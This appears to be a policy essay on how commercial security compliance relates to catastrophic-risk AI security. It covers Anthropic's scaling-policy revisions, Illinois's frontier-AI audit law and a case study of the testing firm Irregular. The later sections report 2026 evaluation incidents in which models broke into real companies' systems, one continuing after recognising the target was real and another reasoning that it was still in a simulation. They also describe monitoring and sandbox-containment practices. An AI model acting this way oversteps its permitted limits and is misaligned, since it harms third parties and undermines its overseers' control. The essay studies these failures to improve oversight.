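American businesses often ask a software supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines the controls the supplier chose to protect customers' data. In the more demanding version, the firm also checks samples of records to see whether those controls worked over several months. ISO 42001 is a newer international standard for managing AI. To be certified, a company must show that it has a process for assessing the risks of its AI systems, that someone is responsible for that process, and that managers review it.

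Neither audit requires a company to withstand a foreign intelligence service or a model that works against it. The table compares typical audit checks with stricter measures. Most of the measures against states come from plans in Anthropic's (2026) history of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and most of those against misaligned models come from the policy's current version.

| What an ordinary audit might check | What a state attacker also calls for | What a misaligned model also calls for |
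|---|---|---|
| Employees have only the access their jobs require | Several people's approval for temporary access to model weights | The same limits on models, and review of the code they write |
| Staff keep logs and follow up alerts | Decoy weights that expose an intruder the logs missed | Monitoring that works even if the model tries to evade it |
| Employees receive security training | Mock attacks in which an employee helps the attacker | Evidence that the model doesn't deceive or sabotage its users |
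| Offices have locks and visitor records | Sweeps for hidden listening devices | Little extra, because the model is already inside |

A company could add many of these measures to the controls its SOC 2 auditor examines. But few customers would choose a supplier because it had decoy weights, so the company would pay for them and win few sales.

Ordinary audits are still a useful foundation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called for the company to follow SOC 2 and ISO 42001 where appropriate, along with RAND's report on model weights. It also called for more searching audits, in which outsiders would check the company's assumptions about who might attack it and test a sample of its controls. Expert attackers who had done well in competitions would also try to break in. Commercial security work is an obvious way to qualify to carry out these audits.

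### A developer that wrote its own checklist

Anthropic's experience with its policy provides some evidence of crowding out. The policy originally matched a model's dangerous abilities with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The ASL-3 standard covered misuse of a model to make weapons, and theft of its weights by criminals and most other non-state attackers.

Anthropic's policy at first required tests for dangerous abilities every three months. Anthropic found that this deadline forced teams to favor frequent tests over thorough ones, and later extended the interval to six months. One round had finished three days late because staff were improving their methods for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic recorded the delay as a failure to meet the letter of the policy, although it had produced better tests.

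Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy, describes a bigger distortion in a personal post about its 2026 rewrite. To meet the ASL-3 standard, staff put a great deal of effort into limiting how fast data could leave the company's systems, because weights are very large files and a slow connection makes them hard to steal. He considers this a reasonable bet, but worries that focusing on weights led the company to underinvest in the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that help against all sorts of attacks.

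In this case, a catastrophe-specific requirement may have crowded out ordinary security, the reverse of what critics of compliance usually fear. Ordinary security mattered later in 2026, when a misconfigured test environment let Anthropic's models break into real systems. Better protection for the weights would not have prevented those break-ins. But the work on data flows had wider benefits. Anthropic reports that it had to learn how data was leaving its systems, which made attacks easier to detect.

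Karnofsky also warns that safety-minded employees often do much of the work such a policy creates, which can take them away from more important problems. When staff think a requirement is unreasonable, they may satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose.

Written requirements can also protect measures that would otherwise lose out. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks about weapons without something like the policy. Researchers gave priority to the weapons filters largely because of the policy. Other departments then had to build the filters into products, deal with customers' complaints and decide who could have an exemption. The policy made it clear to all of them that this was a company goal, and one officer followed the decisions that affected that goal. Karnofsky is still unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

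This account comes from one insider who had pushed for the rewrite for about a year, so he had a reason to stress the old policy's faults. A stronger test would compare what security teams at several developers worked on before and after a new requirement, but developers would have to disclose how they divide their staff's time.

### The insiders left out in May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. Until then, the only insiders explicitly excluded from its scope were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new version excluded every "sophisticated insider", meaning anyone who had continuing access, or could request temporary access, to systems that process model weights. About a week later, the company announced that ASL-3 protections were in place.

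One critic accused Anthropic of quietly lowering the standard at the last minute so that the company could meet it. Outsiders also couldn't tell how many people the exclusion covered. One reader had expected 50 to 100, but thought a broader definition proposed during the debate would cover 2,000 to 3,000.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. It worried that large numbers of amateurs would use an unguarded model to make weapons, but thought they were more likely to get such a model through a jailbreak than through theft. The few employees capable of stealing the weights therefore added little to the risk. It also worried about models automating AI research, but saw the main danger there as a model sabotaging the company from within, which doesn't require stolen weights.

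The first reason is weaker than it looks, because if a single employee published the weights, every amateur would have access to a model without safeguards. The second is a good reason to add protections against models, but it doesn't justify dropping the ones against people.

Nothing suggests that customers' audits caused the change. Time pressure is a more likely explanation, because the policy would have restricted the release of a model that needed ASL-3 protections but lacked both them and an adequate substitute. Karnofsky recalls that staff disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it should stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time they had. When it announced the protections, Anthropic promised to keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

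### Compliance, cost or competition

The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped this commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The old policy had also implied protection at about RAND's fourth security level for more dangerous models. The new policy instead recommends that level of protection to the whole industry.

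Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite:

- It was often unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- The strictest requirements were very hard for one company to meet alone.

It can be unclear whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, as happened with biology. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the results didn't show that the risk was high, and longer studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before they finished.

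According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to withstand state attackers by then without pausing AI development, possibly for years, or restricting it so heavily that the effect would be similar. He also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have had such serious consequences. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgements as a result.

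The researchers at GovAI at first reacted rather negatively to the rewrite, but came to see it more favourably. They point out that Anthropic didn't lower any existing protection, and that an escape clause had always made its promise to pause conditional. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They remain concerned that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that other companies may use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

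Cost and competition therefore explain the shortfall better than customers' compliance demands do. Anthropic kept the safeguards it could afford and dropped commitments that might have forced it to stop while rivals continued. A company may prefer to blame its rivals instead of its own priorities, but the size of the task supports the same explanation. Anthropic expected the ASL-3 standard to require 5% to 10% of its employees to work on security or related tasks. As an invented example, a company of 3,000 would need 150 to 300 people for this work. If a fifth of them only prepared for audits, also an invented figure, ending every audit would free 30 to 60 people. They could do much useful work, but they couldn't supply the government help that RAND expects the highest security level to require.

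Commercial priorities can still crowd out cheaper measures. Anthropic admits in its current policy that some safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". To protect that work, it publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of non-binding goals, and reports its progress on them. By April 2026, it had met two of the goals by starting ambitious research projects on security and finishing an internal report on data retention. Starting a project is easy to verify, but it doesn't show that the company is more secure. Anthropic has since replaced the goal of starting security projects with more detailed ones.

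GovAI suggests that Anthropic could also commit to minimum staffing or investment for the goals in its roadmap. This would directly address crowding out, because a manager could no longer quietly reassign the last monitoring engineer to work on a compliance certificate.

### When compliance pays for expertise

Some practitioners think that compliance helps more than it hurts. A new rule forces companies to set aside money, some of which pays for training, and some of the people trained may later work on catastrophic risk even if they did not care about it at first.

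The founder of an Australian AI security company says most organisations had little interest in discussing highly capable AI, but would pay for help with privacy, regulation and their reputations. The company now sells cybersecurity teams a course that it markets mainly on compliance, risk management and job prospects. Participants train a model, build a system around it and attack it. They also learn about more extreme dangers, including the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI that destroys everything in pursuit of a trivial goal. The founder reports that participants are alarmed by the end and think something should be done.

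This testimony comes from someone who sells the course, and alarm at the end of a course may fade. The founder also says that people who want to help often can't find a way, because most of the jobs they see are in ordinary company security, governance or compliance.

Even a small effect could matter, though. If 500 people took such a course and 2% of them moved into work on catastrophic risk (both invented figures), the field would gain ten people, which would more than make up for losing the founder. If nobody moved, the field would only have lost the founder. The founder could find out how many moved by asking participants a year later what they are working on.

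Anthropic's policy provides somewhat better evidence that requirements create capacity. Karnofsky credits it with making the company build up its security team more aggressively. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version, and GovAI counts 11 other companies that have done so. But the requirements in these cases concerned catastrophic risk, so they don't show that a SOC 2 audit would eventually lead a company to care about misaligned models.

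### Putting catastrophe on the auditor's list

Lawmakers could reduce crowding out by making catastrophic risk part of compliance. Illinois has gone furthest in America with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

The law requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and update it every year. According to the bill's summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the framework must cover catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and the risks from models that developers use internally, among other subjects. Customers' audits rarely cover the risks from internally used models.

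Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that an independent auditor must check each year whether a large developer is complying with the law and assess its internal compliance controls. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. California and New York have similar laws but don't require independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a broader shift from trusting developers' own reports to verifying them.

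The head of security in the earlier example would now have a deadline for her monitoring project if the developer had promised it in its framework. But developers write their own frameworks. A developer that promises two-person control of its weights can fail an audit on that point, but would be hard to fault if it had promised only "appropriate controls". Audits could therefore encourage developers to promise less, much as the heavy burden of crossing a threshold created pressure to find that Anthropic's models had not crossed it.

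The law makes such a retreat easier to see. A developer has to publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days. Anthropic explained its May 2025 change in the policy's changelog, so the rule would probably have made little difference in that case, but other developers may be less forthcoming. Large developers must also let employees report concerns anonymously, update those who do every month, and give directors a summary every quarter. An engineer could use this channel to report that a promised safeguard had lost its staff.

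An audit can also become a check on paperwork. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of its policy, which covers whether the company followed the main procedures but not whether they made anyone safer. The Illinois audits could have much the same limit unless auditors count a control that doesn't work as a failure to comply.

### Compliance as a route to influence

The rules on catastrophic risk began with people who were open about their concern with it, not with the SOC 2 and ISO compliance work that customers pay for. Karnofsky and METR, the donor-funded evaluation group, developed the idea of responsible scaling policies and pitched it to companies in 2023. They did not first earn influence by selling security. The resulting frameworks helped shape the laws in California and New York, and Illinois based much of its own law on those.

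Ordinary auditors gain access to a company's systems, but the company hires them to check agreed controls, so asking for protection against a scheming model would go beyond their job. The audits required in Illinois may give commercial security firms a better opportunity, but the law also requires checks for conflicts of interest. Under its own rules for outside reviews of its risk reports, Anthropic should not choose a team whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. A firm that had spent years selling security to AI developers in the hope of influencing them might be disqualified because of its clients.

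The Illinois law binds developers more strongly than any company policy, since a developer can rewrite its own policy. The governor signed it five days before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so it was not a response to the summer's incidents. California and New York were already acting, so some state would probably have passed another law on frontier AI, but it might not have required independent audits. It is unclear who first proposed the audits.

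Auditors have until 2028 to decide what evidence they will accept. They might read a developer's policy on monitoring its internal models, or ask to see the monitor catch a model that testers had told to evade it. A security engineer who has conducted ordinary audits would know how often a company's controls exist only on paper, and could help write the more demanding test.

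## Irregular: from a catastrophic-risk grant to a venture-backed company

Irregular, an Israeli company that tests how well AI models can hack, has followed the path described by the influence thesis further than most organisations. It received an early grant from a donor worried about catastrophe, gained the leading AI developers as customers, and raised venture capital. In 2026 its tests went wrong, and models from four developers broke into real organisations' systems.

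### From Pattern Labs to Irregular

Dan Lahav, a former AI researcher at IBM, and Omer Nevo, a former development manager at Google Research, founded Irregular in 2023 as Pattern Labs. According to Open Philanthropy's *Pattern Labs*, the funder (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a two-year grant of $6.8 million in February 2024. The grant came from the funder's work on global catastrophic risks, but its stated purpose was broad. The money would support software and analysis for reducing "the security risks of advanced and emerging technologies", which an ordinary investor might also have wanted to fund.

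Lahav was working on a clearly catastrophic risk at the time, as a co-author of RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights. The company was also winning AI developers' trust. Irregular took part in the security evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and a month later it said that several leading developers were using its testing platform.

In September 2025 the company announced its new name and $80 million in funding. Calcalist's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits* reports that the venture capital firm Sequoia invested $30 million first. About $50 million followed a few weeks later from Sequoia, Redpoint and others. Irregular then had 25 employees and millions of dollars in revenue. Investors had put in almost 12 times as much as the original grant. By August 2026 the company had about 45 staff, according to The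 Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*

### What it gained

Irregular's main gain was access to models before their release. The company says in *Introducing Frontier AI Security* that OpenAI cited Irregular's evaluations in the system cards for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5, and that Google DeepMind researchers used Irregular's platform in a paper on AI cyberattacks. Irregular also wrote a paper with Anthropic on confidential inference, which runs a model inside protected hardware so that the machine's operator can't read what is being processed.

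Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* goes further, claiming that the UK government and Anthropic both use SOLVE, Irregular's framework for judging cyber risks from models. Irregular says that it helps the UK government vet models' cyber capabilities, and Calcalist names the government as a client, but neither links the government to SOLVE. The evidence that Irregular works with the government is therefore stronger than the evidence that the government uses SOLVE. Sequoia was announcing an investment, so it had an obvious reason to make Irregular look good, and it also lists GPT-4 among the system cards that cite the company, which Irregular does not.

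Irregular's position would be hard for a newcomer to copy. Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor* recounts a CNBC interview in which an AI specialist at another startup named METR and Apollo Research among the few other organisations with similar expertise. Neither organisation began by selling security.

### What it says it is for

In its 2025 announcement, Irregular describes its mission as "protecting the world in the time of increasingly capable and sophisticated AI systems". It says its work is "not about governance or theory" but about practical tools, yet it also takes credit for helping to set the agenda for global AI security policy through the RAND report. A company selling to AI developers might play down governance to reassure them, so the remark about governance is only modest evidence of what the founders cared about.

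Business customers are prominent in the other statements from that month. Lahav told Calcalist that "a new market" was opening up, and Sequoia promised that his team would protect "the enterprises of tomorrow". In TBPN Digest's interview summary, *Dan Lahav on Irregular's emergence from stealth* (2025), he described how companies' existing defences would fail against AI agents. But he also named the misuse of advanced models for biological and chemical attacks as a near-term threat.

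Irregular still mentioned catastrophe when it described itself, but it now made a sales pitch as well. The change may be smaller than it looks, because donors and investors expect to hear different things. The grant had already been for security software, and after the investment Irregular continued to test frontier models.

### How models got out of its tests

Many of Irregular's tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. The model works on the assumption that the target is fictional and that the internet is out of reach, but in the spring of 2026 models sometimes did have internet access during these tests.

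Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) confirms that all three break-ins the company disclosed in July began with tests in Irregular's environment. Anthropic found them by reviewing its own records and told Irregular on 27 July. Two days later Irregular reported a similar case to OpenAI, as OpenAI (2026) later disclosed. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reports that the model also changed the other company's internal systems. Meta blamed the incident on "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement quoted by Willison (2026).

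Google's cases came out last. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told the developers in late July, but Google did not confirm until September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. Google's reason, according to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, was that the model had done the companies no damage. The Antena 3 article wrongly connects Irregular with the Hugging Face hack, which came from OpenAI's own internal test.

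| Developer and model | What the model did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Broke into a company whose domain matched the fictional target's name, and reached several hundred rows of production data | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems | Persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation |
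| Anthropic, internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |
| OpenAI, model not named | Broke into a real website with the fictional target's name | Appears to have mistaken the site for part of the test |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Exploited a flaw in another company's systems | Unclear |
| Google, Gemini | Guessed one password and used published credentials to enter two other companies | Stopped in all three cases, according to Google |

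### Irregular's explanation

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* focuses on the matching name. The firm's engineers had built a test of whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. They usually check that the company names they invent aren't already in use, but this time they missed a little-known domain with the same name. Because someone had left internet access on, a few models attacked the real site instead of the simulated one.

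Irregular says the whole problem came from "a single evaluation scenario". That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report, in which each of the three incidents involved a different scenario and only one depended on a matching name. All three incidents involved an open internet connection. Irregular also told reporters that the incidents involved no "sophisticated cyber action". Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, contrasts this with how hard Mythos 5 worked to publish its package. The model tried to get a phone number to open an email account, failed, and found an email provider that didn't require one. It had noted early on that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real, but then took the date, 2026, as proof that the setting was staged.

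Constantin treats the break-ins as one supplier's mistake, not as four developers losing control of four models. That is a fair account of how the models reached the internet, but it doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 carried on once it knew it was attacking a real company. Anthropic has since attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: the models reasoned their way to convenient conclusions, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

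The break-ins were also easy to miss. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found only six in which a model broke into a real system. Someone who read a random 1% of the transcripts would have had about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six. Irregular adds that its tests produce a lot of suspicious-looking activity by design, and that the trouble usually started hundreds of steps into a run. It also says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete thousands of simulations. Developers' release schedules may therefore have left little time for checking. Even so, Irregular sells the ability to find security failures, and it learned of this one from a customer.

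Irregular was also slow to tell the public. On 7 August, Martin reported that Irregular had declined to say whether any other clients were affected. Irregular later said that it had already told Google by then, but Google's involvement stayed secret for another six weeks. Irregular said it had waited to publish its report until its customers had commented publicly. Security suppliers normally keep such matters confidential, which is one reason customers trust them with unreleased models. In this case, confidentiality also kept outsiders from knowing how widely a failure of control had spread.

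### What changed for outside testers

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models after the break-ins. It resumed them with new practices, and asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them:

- Tests run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default, and someone checks this before each evaluation.
- Under close supervision, the model first tries to escape from the sandbox, with orders to stop and report if it succeeds.
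- Prompts tell the model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that there is no internet.
- A monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the exercise if the model leaves its permitted targets.

Under the new practices, testers must also confirm that each challenge can be solved, because an agent given an impossible task often looks for another way to finish it. The Indian Express reports that Irregular has sometimes given models impossible tasks and scored their methods, so this requirement may rule out one of its techniques.

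OpenAI said it would review how it agrees the scope of outside tests and when it allows internet access or lowered safeguards. It also promised to keep working with Irregular. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta about its own containment and who had authorised a test with reduced safeguards, which suggests that developers can't pass all the responsibility to a supplier.

Governments tightened their practices too. In a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents deliberately given internet access acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter internet controls, real-time monitoring and redesigned tests, which allowed most evaluations to resume around the start of October. Two weeks later, NIST, NSA and CISA advised anyone evaluating advanced agents to assume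 the agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

Contracts still need improvement. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes that every evaluation should leave a record of the setup used. If a tester discovered a fault three months later, a customer could find out whether its own runs had been affected.

The break-ins don't seem to have ruined Irregular's business. The jobs site Simplify mentions a report of a $1.5 billion funding round in September 2026. But Simplify also implies that OpenAI became a client only after the July disclosures, which is wrong by at least a year, so the funding claim needs better confirmation.

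### Whether access became influence

The answer to the first two of the five questions is yes, since customers paid for Irregular's work and it gained a place in several developers' testing processes. But commercial work alone can't explain its early access. Lahav's work with RAND had probably helped Irregular's reputation, and the donor's grant was paying for security software while Irregular was evaluating Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

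The third question is harder to answer. Irregular recommends safeguards to developers after its tests, and some of these may be specific to catastrophic risk, but the recommendations are private. Its clearest public request for catastrophe-specific measures is still in the RAND report, which came out before most of its commercial success. Since the break-ins, it has called for shared standards on internet access and containment in tests. These would help to prevent a loss of control, and few ordinary customers would think to ask for them. But Irregular's own containment had just failed, and any supplier in that position would have made the same request to protect its reputation.

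Developers and governments did adopt such measures. Anthropic's practices bind testers fairly strongly, because it can refuse to share an unreleased model with anyone who won't follow them, though it can also change them whenever it likes. But Anthropic developed these practices for companies like Irregular to follow, so the influence visible here is Anthropic's, as a customer, over its suppliers.

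The answer to the fifth question is therefore mostly yes. The break-ins gave developers an urgent reason to contain tests better, and the British institute's separate incident would also have pushed them to do so. Irregular's error probably did more to tighten testing than any request it is known to have made.

The evidence only half supports the view that Irregular gained influence and used it. The company gained access, but there is no public evidence that a developer adopted a catastrophe-specific measure because Irregular asked. The claim that customers changed its aims has some support in how the company presents itself, but less in the work it does. Testing whether a model can run a cyberattack on its own is useful to someone worried about catastrophe, whether a donor or a developer pays for it.

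That makes Irregular a better example for the overlap view, with a large qualification. Developers can learn from its tests that a model is dangerous before its public release, but in 2026 some of those tests also gave models running without their usual safeguards a route to real victims. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI's ability to attack, similarly said in The Indian Express that developers need companies like Irregular and that the testers need better safeguards.

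The grant may have been a cheap way for the donor to start a capable testing company. If investors would have backed Lahav and Nevo anyway, the grant brought the company's work forward by at most about a year and a half, the time between the award and the announcement of venture funding. That could still have been valuable, because those months included the RAND report and the company's first published work on Claude.

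Irregular has promised a white paper on how to run such tests safely, which could be a small test of whether commercial security work wins influence for catastrophic-risk measures. A tester with two or three days to run thousands of simulations might reasonably ask developers for more time, but for Irregular that would mean asking its customers to delay their releases.
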